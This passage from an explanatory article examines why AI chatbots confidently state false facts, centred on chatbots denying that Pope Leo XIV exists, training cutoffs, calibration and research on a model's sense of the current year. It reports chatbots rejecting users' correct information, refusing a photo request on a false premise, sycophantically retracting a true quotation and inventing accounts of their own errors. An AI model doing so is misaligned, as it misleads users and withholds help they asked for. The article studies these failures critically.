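# Confident factual errors by AI models about real people, and the need for human checking

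## How a language model comes to state a fact

AI chatbots sometimes give false information about real people in the same confident tone as their correct answers. Some errors are trivial. Others have linked people to crimes they did not commit, and in 2025 several chatbots told users that Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, did not exist. A plausible but false statement that nothing given to the program supports is usually called a *hallucination*, though people also use the word loosely for any mistake by an AI system.

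A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers. We can see how the model comes to state a fact, true or false, by following one question through it. "Who is the pope?" is a useful example because it has one right answer, which changed in the spring of 2025.

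### From question to answer

Software first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text the model works with. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so "Who is the pope?" comes to around five tokens. The cuts depend on spelling, spaces and capitals, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens.

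The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next, given all the text so far? Say the answer has got as far as "The current pope is". The probabilities might be 70 percent for "Francis" and 20 percent for "Leo", with the last 10 percent spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. (These figures are invented, to show the mechanism.) The program picks one token, usually with some chance in the pick, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer ends. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

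P(t₁ … tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents whether the answer is true. Truth affects the product only indirectly, because training has usually made true continuations more probable than false ones.

Because chance plays a part in picking each token, the same question can get different answers on different tries, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* acknowledges. With the invented figures above, seven conversations in ten would name Francis and two in ten would name Leo. Each token picked also becomes part of the text the model continues. After "Francis", the probable continuation is something like "elected in 2013", which is true of Francis, and every such detail makes the wrong answer look better researched. Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before the visible answer and can use them to revise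 a first guess, but they generate those tokens in the same way.

### What the weights hold

The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. OpenAI gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the completions are close to random. After each attempt, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. This stage, called pre-training, repeats the process over millions of sentences.

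Training leaves the model with a set of patterns. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases", which is a fair description for ordinary facts, although models can reproduce some often-repeated passages word for word. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, a 2026 paper, describes an idealized case of how recall could work. As the network processes the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan", one of its layers combines them into a single pattern of activity that represents the basketball player. Weights connect that pattern to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and activate them. In this case, the connecting weights are the stored fact, and there is no separate entry that reads "Jordan, Michael: basketball".

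Twelve years of news and encyclopedia text built up a strong association in the model's weights between "current pope" and "Francis". Nothing attached to that association records when it was true or who vouched for it. A database of office-holders would have a row for the papacy with a name, a start date and perhaps a source, and a clerk could change the row in a minute. To change the model's answer, the developer has to train the model further, edit its weights, or include newer text in its input.

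A model that has only been pre-trained is also poor at conversation. Given "Who is the pope?", it might continue with another quiz question, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which the model learns to respond as an assistant would from example conversations and ratings of its answers. OpenAI describes a similar division for GPT-4. Anthropic (2026) describes pre-training Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and varied data to acquire language, followed by "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. A chatbot's direct, obliging tone and its readiness to answer come largely from post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

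### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text, and it always comes before the model's release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model has a cutoff of June 2026 and went on sale on September 1, 2026. Older models stay in use long after release, so a user's question often comes a year or more after the cutoff.

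The cutoff date is also less exact than it looks. Anthropic has published several for one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* reproduces the instructions that Anthropic places before conversations, which put the "reliable" cutoff at the end of January 2025. Both dates can be right, because people go on writing about an event for years. The last months before the end of the data are therefore thinly covered, and events in those months have little effect on the model's weights. The papal election of May 2025 falls between the two dates. Haiku 4.5 was probably trained on some text about Leo XIV, and on far more in which the pope is Francis.

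The reported cutoff date can also mislead. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated an "effective" cutoff for particular sources, such as Wikipedia, and found that for many models it differed drastically from the cutoff the developer reported. The paper attributes the mismatch to old duplicates that survive data cleaning and to web archives whose contents are older than the archive's own date. It gives the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when its knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022.

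Asking a model for its training cutoff date is not a reliable way to find it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' cutoff dates with the dates their models gave. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's date was January 2025 and the model's answer was April 2024. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's date was August 2023 and the model's answer was 2021.

By October 2026, every current model listed in Anthropic's *Models overview* had a June 2026 cutoff, so their training data includes a year of text about Leo XIV. The models now have the same difficulty with events since June 2026.

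### Two routes to an answer

Developers usually place a system prompt before the user's question, with instructions and background that most users never see. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the current date among the things this text supplies, and the prompt for Haiku 4.5 has a slot for it. The Haiku 4.5 prompt also tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2025 would when talking to someone from today. For elected officials, the model should give the latest name it has and add that things may have changed. With search turned off, it should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after January 2025.

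These instructions are sensible, but the model processes them as more text to continue from, so they shift its probabilities without changing its weights. Developers therefore tend to add single facts to the prompt by hand. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points to a line in the older model's prompt that named Donald Trump as the current president. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied this because of its cutoff and the many texts about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the line once a newer model had a later cutoff. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a similar notice about a government order that had briefly taken two Claude models off the market. It included an instruction not to deny that the suspension had happened. This method works for presidents and for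 news about the developer, but nobody will write such a line for every bishop, mayor and football coach.

Web search is the more general remedy. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the pages it returns, and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model still generates its answer token by token, but because "Leo XIV" now appears in the text it is given, "Leo" becomes by far the most probable name. A model can therefore answer from its weights alone or from fetched pages, which it still needs its weights to interpret.

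*Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* describes a conversation in which a National Catholic Register journalist got an answer from ChatGPT's weights and then one from a web search. The first denied that there had ever been a Pope Leo XIV. When asked to look online, the chatbot answered correctly. Unless links appear beside the text, a reader may have no way to tell whether an answer came from the weights or a search, and the wording seldom helps. Outsiders also cannot fully inspect the instructions models receive for answering with search. The prompts in Anthropic's *System prompts* apply to some chats with search turned off, and Anthropic does not publish the ones it uses with search on.

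### Four kinds of error

The two routes fail in different ways, and it is worth keeping the failures apart because they call for different cures.

An *outdated answer* is one that used to be true. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, though Josh Shapiro was governor by then. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left in December 2020, well before the cutoff. An outdated answer may therefore be older than the latest one in the training text.

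A *false denial* is the claim that a real person, event or document does not exist. A clear example is "Pope Leo XIV does not exist", from a ChatGPT conversation in October 2025. False denials come from the same gap in the training text as outdated answers, but they do more damage because they contradict a user who has the facts right.

An *invented fact* was never true. Elbadry and colleagues asked the same Llama model who coaches NK Lokomotiva, a Croatian club, in 2026. It answered Bilić, which is plausible because a well-known Croatian coach has that name, but the name appears nowhere in their record of people who have held the job. Newer training text will help only if someone has written enough about the post.

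*Misreading a fetched source* can happen when a chatbot searches the web for an answer. Suppose a search returns an article in which Leo XIV speaks about the last illness of Francis, and the chatbot reports that Leo XIV is ill. The page is correct and current, and the link beside the answer works, so only a person who opens the page will notice the error. Errors can also arise when the page is old. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns outdated documents that override an answer the model would otherwise have got right, so turning on search can occasionally make an answer less accurate.

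### Assurance, abstention and calibration

When people are unsure of a name, they usually slow down or say "I think", which tells the listener to be careful. A language model's prose carries much less of this signal, because the model learns grammar and tone from every sentence of its training text, while any particular fact appears in only a few. The model therefore learns to write well long before it learns who coaches NK Lokomotiva, and it writes equally well whether or not it knows the answer.

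Elbadry and colleagues tested whether measurements of a model could identify facts that had changed since its training. They asked six models 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They first tried methods that measure uncertainty, such as how widely the token probabilities spread or how much repeated answers disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57. A detector that the researchers trained on the network's internal activity scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

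It is not certain what that detector picks up. No model can contain news of a change that came after its training text ended, so the signal may partly reflect which posts often change holders. In a second test, the researchers put identical questions to an older and a newer model. The detector fired only on the model whose text ended before the change, so the wording of the question cannot be the whole explanation. The models were small, with cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, and the largest current ones may behave differently. Still, the failure of the uncertainty measures matters in practice because some systems run a search only when the model's output looks uncertain. An outdated answer does not look uncertain, so those systems may never run the search that would have corrected it.

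A model can also abstain, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, treats abstention as a spectrum, with partial forms such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of the behavior, also counts "I am not sure", "I can't say", and answers that point out a problem with the question. An answer of that last kind can be a confident falsehood, such as "There has never been a Pope Leo XIV", so abstention is useful only when it leaves the matter open.

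How often a model declines to answer affects how its test scores should be read. Anthropic asks its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marks each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong ones. Both numbers can rise together only if the model declines less often, and accuracy alone would not have shown the increase in wrong answers.

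*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of every 100 answers a model gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every level p. Calibration differs from accuracy, so a model that is right half the time and reports 50 percent confidence in each answer is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

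Chatbots seldom display the confidence that definition refers to. Token probabilities are one possible source, but they measure the likelihood of a particular piece of text, so "Francis", "Pope Francis" and "Jorge Bergoglio" split the probability of a single answer. The model's own words are another, but it picks a word like "definitely" in the same way as the name that follows. Calibration is also a property of a large batch of answers and depends on what is in the batch. A model may be well calibrated on settled questions and badly overconfident about any office that changed hands after its training cutoff.

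## Chatbots that said Pope Leo XIV does not exist

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and on May 8 the cardinals of the Catholic Church elected Robert Francis Prevost, an American, to succeed him. He took the name Leo XIV. The press covered the election for weeks, so it was very easy to check. Chatbots still denied it for more than a year. We know this because the people they contradicted published the conversations.

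### Thirteen months of denials

*Illustrating ChatGPT Weakness on Current Events* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reproduces an early example from May 13, five days after the election. The blogger asked about the new pope's mother. ChatGPT replied that the Church had not elected a new pope and that Francis was still pope. It instead gave some facts about the mother of Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle, whom it called a "possible future Pope", and offered to look for recent news. Its next answer linked to news sites and correctly described the new pope's mother, Mildred Martínez Prevost, a school librarian in Chicago.

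A model could not be expected to learn about the election from its training text within five days, yet ChatGPT's answer began "As of today, May 13, 2025". ChatGPT probably got the date from its system prompt and the name of the pope from its weights, where the information was months old at best. As a result, it gave an old fact with that day's date. Most of the later denials begin in much the same way.

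On October 31, months after the election, Jonah McKeown of the National Catholic Register tested five AI products. ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered that Leo XIV did not exist. Perplexity, a search engine that answers with a language model, and Google's Gemini identified him immediately.

ChatGPT correctly told one of McKeown's colleagues that the cardinals had elected Prevost on May 8, but it also said that Francis was alive, had resigned because of his health, and was living in a monastery inside the Vatican. These false details match the story of Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013 and moved to that same monastery. The model's training data may have described Francis as alive, while the news of a new pope came from another source. It may then have combined the two using Benedict's story, the best-known case of a living pope with a successor.

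In January 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Howard Chua-Eoan asked two chatbots to find the text of Leo's first Christmas message. Gemini, which had passed the October test, answered that any mention of a Pope Leo XIV "appears to be a digital hallucination or fictional placeholder". Chua-Eoan (2026), in *Pope Leo's first year challenged Trump, AI and the rich*, reports that ChatGPT also denied there was such a pope, though it would guess what commentators might write about a "hypothetical" one.

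The Irish Times' *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me* describes a writer's attempt, a month later, to make a joke present for a devout relative, a photograph with the pope in her husband's place. ChatGPT produced a picture of a man in papal robes who was not Leo. When the writer pointed this out, it agreed, but added that there was no Leo XIV and offered Leo XIII, who died in 1903. The writer replied that Leo XIV was the current pope, and ChatGPT answered that it needed "to correct that gently but clearly". The writer then typed in capital letters that Francis was dead. ChatGPT replied that Francis had not died in 2025 "in verified real-world history", and that it could not present false facts as if they were real.

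That reply sounds carefully fact-checked, but nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT had looked anything up. It also gave the false claim as a reason to refuse the user's request, so the user got false information and didn't get the help they had asked for.

More cases followed the release of Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, by the Vatican on May 25, 2026. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), its subjects include the danger that the race to build AI could weaken truth and turn people into data points. People discussed the encyclical with chatbots, and some of the answers were good. *Magnificent Humanity* (2026), a blog post from May 27, consists of a Gemini answer with the right pope and title and a sensible outline.

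The newsletter post *AI goes to confession* reports a worse result. Its writer read the encyclical with Gemini's help, drafted an article about it, and pasted the draft into Gemini for a fact-check. Gemini replied that Francis was the reigning pope in 2026 and that Prevost was a cardinal in charge of the Vatican department for bishops. It added that Leo XIV was fictional and the encyclical was therefore "also not a real document". A user who trusted this fact-check would have discarded an accurate article.

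In June a journalist at the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita described a similar conversation with the free version of Gemini 3.5 Flash in *AI skasowała Leona XIV. Historia absurdalnej pomyłki sztucznej inteligencji* ("AI deleted Leo XIV"). Gemini again described Prevost as a cardinal in the Vatican, and added that an extremely detailed "fictional scenario" online had him becoming pope. If Gemini had fetched real news pages before writing this, it mistook a large body of accurate reporting for fiction, and a web search would not have been enough to correct it. It may instead have made up the scenario to explain what the user was telling it.

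In the conversations so far, the false answer went to someone who knew it was wrong, but an automated news site published one. PulseAugur's *Pope Leo XIV releases AI-themed encyclical 'Magnifica Humanitas'* includes a short summary, labeled as Gemini's work, that correctly reports the document's release. Next to it is a note, apparently also machine-written, that explains the story's ranking. According to the note, the story "appears to be a fictional or satirical piece", partly because the encyclical has "a future date". The date was May 15, 2026, the day Leo signed it. The page links to the full text on the Vatican's website, so anyone who clicked the link would have seen that the note was wrong. There is no sign that a person read the note before it was published.

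At a lunch in Madrid on June 8, 2026, Pope Leo told Spain's bishops that he had asked an AI system what the pope should say to them. The answer began "Pope Francis would say". Leo replied that he thought there was another pope now, and the system's next answer confirmed that it was Pope Leo. Yago de la Cierva, an organizer of the visit, gave this account in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Jokes in Spain*. Guzik's *Pope Leo jokes AI still thinks Francis is pope* reports nearly the same words from an unnamed source close to the bishops' conference.

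This story is weak evidence. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, notes that nobody recorded the moment and that it was not part of the official speeches. We have only other people's retellings of a joke about an unnamed chatbot. The error it describes is also milder than the others. The chatbot gave an outdated name and dropped it at the first objection, whereas ChatGPT in the Irish Times case rejected two corrections in a row.

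### One exchange, step by step

McKeown's article in the National Catholic Register shows most clearly how a false denial develops. The sequence spans two conversations, one in which a colleague of McKeown's argued with a chatbot and another in which a chatbot reversed its denial to McKeown.

The colleague asked ChatGPT about Opus Dei, a Catholic organization, and the answer mentioned Francis as the current pope. This was an ordinary outdated answer. The question wasn't about the pope, so it had little to prompt a web search, and the model gave the name that its training text made most probable.

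The colleague then wrote that the current pope was Leo XIV, and ChatGPT replied that Leo XIV did not exist. The model generated its reply from text that included this claim, which could have changed the answer. But it was one short claim without a source, and the model had been trained on twelve years of text about Pope Francis. Developers also don't want a chatbot to accept every claim a user makes. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, describes the model as "willing to push back on users". That is the right behavior when a user claims that the moon landing was staged, but a model whose training text ends in 2024 has no good way to tell a true claim about 2025 from a false one.

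ChatGPT's answer also argued that Francis must still be pope because a new pope requires a death or a resignation and then a conclave, the meeting at which cardinals elect a pope, and none of these had happened since 2013. The logic is valid, but the claim that none had happened since 2013 is false, and ChatGPT had no basis for it. At most, its training text contained no report of a papal death up to some point in 2024. The answer went from having no record of these events to stating that they had not happened as of October 2025, the current month.

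Researchers who study these errors face a similar problem when they list things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to made-up concepts, counts a concept as non-existent if it does not appear in a very large collection of web text. That collection stops in 2023, and the paper acknowledges that the method may miss concepts coined later. A chatbot could include the same caution in its answer with a short phrase such as "as of my training data".

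ChatGPT then said that the user was confused because they had come across a joke or a fictional scenario, had mistaken a rumor or a prophecy for news, or were "genuinely misinformed". McKeown found the tone rather patronizing. These explanations were wrong, but they would have been reasonable guesses in early 2024, the period of the model's training text, when anyone writing about a Pope Leo XIV was writing fiction or speculating about the next conclave.

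Explanations like these can make even people who know the facts doubt them. The Irish Times writer was quite sure who the pope was, but reports briefly doubting both his name and whether Francis had died. Someone asking about a less famous person would have had much less knowledge to check the answer against.

In McKeown's own conversation, ChatGPT dropped its denial after he asked it to look online. User corrections had failed, although they reach the model as text just as web pages do. One likely reason for the difference is that news reports are full of names, dates and details that support each other. Another is that developers tell their models to rely on search results. The Opus 4.7 prompt, for example, includes an instruction for Claude to use what its tools return in its answers.

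A plain correction sometimes works. When the newsletter writer objected to the claim that Leo was fictional, Gemini immediately withdrew it and apologized at length. Asking for a search is still better, because it gives the model new information and usually gives the user links to open.

### Right for one user, wrong for another

McKeown warned his readers that ChatGPT might well give them the correct answer, and that results were "hit or miss". Gemini's record is just as mixed. It was right in October, wrong in January, right in the blog post of May 27, and wrong in the newsletter and the Polish newspaper.

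Web search is probably the largest cause. *PhantomBench* notes that recent versions of the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude apps search the web before they answer, and that this often helps them with made-up concepts because the search finds nothing and the model then declines to answer. For a real pope, a search finds thousands of pages. But a search does not run every time. Claude users can switch it off in the settings, and Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, lists search as one of the features the model supports, so an app built on that model may or may not include it.

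The kind of request may also matter. Several of the failures happened while people were using the chatbots for other tasks, such as editing a photograph or checking a draft. Software that decides when to search could easily fail to do so for these requests, because they don't look like questions about the news. This can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also failed when McKeown asked about Leo directly.

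Two people using the same app may also get different models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a system of reasoning, non-reasoning, and router models". The router decides which model will handle a message. *GPT-5 Brings Multimodal and Context-Aware AI to Developers and Businesses* (Crouse, 2025) reported that, at launch, free users could also be moved to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, once they reached a usage limit. Box, which offers GPT-5 mini to its customers, gives the model's training cutoff as May 31, 2024, in its *OpenAI GPT-5 mini model card*. That is four months earlier than the cutoff OpenAI lists for GPT-5. The name at the top of the screen may not change when a different model handles a message.

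Some of the rest comes from chance in picking each token and from earlier messages in the same conversation. With this many causes, a single day's test is a poor guide to which chatbot to trust. The October result favored Gemini, but Gemini gave the wrong answer in Chua-Eoan's conversation in January.

We also can't work out from these cases how often chatbots deny that Leo exists. Each case is only one conversation or a few. People publish strange answers rather than correct ones, so the published cases would look much the same whether the error rate were one in five or one in ten thousand. Rzeczpospolita gives the model version, but most accounts name only the product, so nobody can repeat those tests. To measure the rate, someone would have to ask a fixed question many times under known conditions. Broadcasters who asked several chatbots "Who is the Pope?" came closer to that.

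The cases show that the error happened in at least four widely used products and continued for more than a year.

### A new model with old knowledge

The National Catholic Register's explanation of the problem was mostly sound, but it made the easy mistake of treating GPT-5's release date as proof that the model had information about Leo. It told readers that GPT-5 users could "rest assured" because OpenAI had released the model on August 7, 2025, three months after the election.

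OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, the page for the version used in ChatGPT, lists a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same date for the main model. GPT-5's training text therefore ended more than seven months before the election, while Francis was alive and in office. The model's release date does not show that its training text covered the election. GPT-5 could still give the right answer after a web search or with the news in its prompt. The Register also described GPT-5 as the model for paying users, but OpenAI had opened it to free users on the first day.

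According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google released that model on May 19, 2026, six days before the Vatican published the encyclical. The model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, about 16 months before its release. The Polish journalist was therefore using a model that was only a few weeks old but whose training text ended before Francis died, which makes the denial much less surprising.

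Such gaps arise partly because developers often build a new release on an older model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, is based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google's model card. Later training can make a model better at writing code or following instructions without teaching it much recent news.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing whether models can predict events, calls a model's release date a strict upper bound on its training cutoff, with an exception for system prompts that the developer updates later. A model released in August 2025 cannot have learned from its training text about anything that happened that September, and it may also have learned nothing about the spring before its release.

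Cutoff dates are a better guide, but a model with a cutoff after the election may still deny that Leo exists. The Register gave Claude's cutoff as January 2025 and did not name the version it had tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a likely candidate, since it had come out about a month earlier. *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK*, a news item on the release, gives the same January date. But Anthropic also states that this model's training data ran until July 2025, two months after the election. If this was the version that denied Leo's existence, its training data, like Haiku 4.5's, included a little text about Leo and far more about Francis.

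Google is unusually open about the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. It does not list the domains, so a user cannot tell in advance whether the papacy is one of them.

The newest models should do better on this particular question. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the most capable model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists March 2026, both well after Leo's election.

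### Withdrawing a true statement

The newsletter writer's experience with the encyclical is a reason to be careful about concluding from the denials that chatbots should give in more readily when a user objects.

The writer could not remember whether the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* referred directly to sexual abuse by clergy, and asked Gemini. Gemini quoted a passage in which the document acknowledges the Church's involvement. When the writer asked for confirmation, Gemini retracted the whole answer. It replied that it had "fabricated those exact quotes" and that the section it had named in chapter 5 did not contain them, and it apologized for the confusion. The writer then checked the encyclical and found the quoted language in it.

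The newsletter attributes this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of a chatbot to produce what seems likely to please the user. A request for confirmation can look like doubt, and an apology is a common response to doubt. The user gave no new information suggesting that the quotation was wrong, yet the chatbot withdrew a correct answer. In the Irish Times conversation, by contrast, the chatbot kept its answer even after the user had twice supplied correct information.

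So asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor test of its answer, because it may repeat a false claim or apologize for a correct one. In the newsletter writer's case, only the text of the encyclical settled the question.

Developers have tried to guard against both failures. In its prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic instructs the model to own its mistakes without "excessive apology" or "surrender". There, and in its prompt for Haiku 4.5, it also tells the model not to confirm or deny claims about events after its cutoff when search is off. A model that followed this instruction would have told the Irish Times writer that Leo might well be pope but that it could not confirm this. The instruction cannot reliably produce that reply, because the model must first treat the claim as one about recent events. A model that starts from "no pope named Leo XIV has ever existed" has already treated the claim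 as a mistake about history.

### Asking a chatbot why it was wrong

After ChatGPT corrected itself, McKeown asked why it had denied Leo's existence. It replied that its first answer came from built-in knowledge that ended in June 2024, and its second from a live web search. Many users ask chatbots to explain their errors, and the replies often sound well informed.

This explanation may be right. Search results are part of the text the model receives, so it could correctly report that a search had taken place the second time. But nothing in the conversation stated the cause of the first answer. The model generated its explanation as it had generated the error, by producing a probable continuation of the text, and it had many articles about training cutoffs to draw on. The June 2024 date does not match the September cutoff that OpenAI lists for GPT-5. ChatGPT may have been running a different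 model, or the date may be wrong, since *LLMLagBench* found that models often misstate their own cutoffs.

A chatbot will also explain things that never happened. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger asked ChatGPT to revisit advice it had supposedly given in an earlier conversation, that a startup should hire a giraffe as chief executive. That conversation never took place. The post criticizes journalists who treat a chatbot's apologies and explanations as if they reflected something it had done.

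In a less playful example from the newsletter, Gemini withdrew its quotations from the encyclical and said that, in its "eagerness to back up your draft's premise", it had "over-extrapolated". This seemingly frank account of a fabrication was false, because the language was in the encyclical all along.

Gemini's account of its other mistake, the claim that Leo was fictional, deserves the same caution. Gemini wrote that Francis had been a "heavily indexed historical data point" for over a decade and that it had failed to allow for the 2025 conclave. The newsletter treats this almost as a confession. It is a reasonable general description of outdated answers, but this explanation does not show why Gemini quoted the encyclical when the writer asked about it and then denied that the document existed.

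Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a report on a study of how well chatbots judge their own performance, suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is in its answer. Low confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted, but high confidence is much less informative because the study found that chatbots stayed overconfident even when they had done badly.

To find the cause of a false denial, someone has to ask a known version of the model the same question many times, with search on and off, and compare the answers. An ordinary user can do a small part of this by opening a new conversation, switching search on and asking again.

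## What year a model takes it to be

In the pope conversations, ChatGPT could give the correct date and still answer as if it were a year earlier. Other chatbots have got the date itself wrong. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. He wrote on X that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Google released the model the next day, November 18, according to Goldman (2025), *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training text ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologized. A single Google search was enough, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects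 Its Confusion*.

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Karpathy's post drew replies from people with similar stories, some about the names of political leaders. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user noticed that the model had attributed some 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the user asked about this, the model apologized for "a complete error" but then wrote that April 3, 2025 was "only about a year from now", repeating the mistake.

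The error can also go unnoticed. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The short version of the model's hidden reasoning that Google shows users described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Someone who read only the edited text might never have learned of the mistake.

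The reason is probably the same as for Pope Leo XIV. Most of what people wrote about 2025 before it began was forecast or fiction, and a detailed account of that year's events resembles the fiction. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but researchers at Stanford University have tested whether a model has any consistent notion of the current year, which is a closely related question.

### The year implied by a verb

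van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year in two ways. The first never asks for it. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and recorded how probable it made each possible next word. A model should favor "was" or "were" after a past year, and "is", "are" or "will" after the present year or a future one. They then ran through the years to find where the tense changed:

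implied year = the first year y for which P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

The paper calls this the *associative current year* because it is based on an association between years and verbs. The five verb forms accounted for more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so the test leaves out little of what a model might write next.

The researchers applied the test to 13 base models, which have gone through pre-training only. The implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. A version of the test that also names a month was off by 0.75 years. The method from *Dated Data*, which finds the month whose Wikipedia text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

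When a model's implied year differed from its cutoff year, it was usually earlier. The two years matched in four of the 13 models, and the implied year was earlier in eight and later in one. This is consistent with training data containing little about the last months before a cutoff.

The researchers could also trace the implied year to the training data, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo 2 models. Pre-training has two stages, a large one on general web text and a smaller one on selected text. The researchers counted how often each tense followed the exact words "In [year] there" in samples from both stages. The counts alone implied the year 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the implied year moved from 2022 to 2024 in the larger of the two models they tested, and from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller. The models picked up the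 year from the ordinary use of verbs, so no sentence in the data had to state it.

The larger model links a year to a tense much as it recalls a fact. The researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the position of the year, that indicated whether the year was past. When they replaced the activity along that direction with activity from a different year, the model changed its verb to match the new year.

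### The year a model states

In the second test, the researchers asked directly for the current year. They used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the most probable year in each reply, and averaged the ten. The paper calls this average the *declarative current year*. I will call it the stated year.

Base models do badly on this test. After pre-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, although its training text ran to the end of 2023. It gave its chosen year a probability of about 6 percent. After the first step of post-training, which used example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60 percent.

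To test whether this came from learning to answer questions or from 2023 appearing often in the example conversations, the researchers retrained the smaller model without any example that included a number of 1000 or above. It then stated 2021 every time. So practice at answering questions was enough to make the model consistent, but the years in the examples determined which year it gave. In another version, the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, and the model stated that it was 2223.

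No fixed part of the network produces the stated year. When the researchers switched off parts of the larger model, which ones mattered depended on how the question was worded. They found no single direction like the one behind the verb tenses.

### Trying to move both years

If the two years depend on different parts of the model, a change to one may leave the other where it was. The researchers tried to change both in versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion weights. They used three methods:

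- They put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt.
- They fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further, on conversations in which they had shifted every year by the same amount.
- They edited a small part of the weights directly, once to change the stated year and once to change the implied one.

The results for three of the target years show the pattern. Each cell gives the stated year first and the implied year second.

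| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2029 | Target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988 / 2022 | 2029 / 2029 | 2041 / 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2041 / 2040 |
| Editing weights for the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2041 / 2020 |
| Editing weights for the implied year | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2041 |

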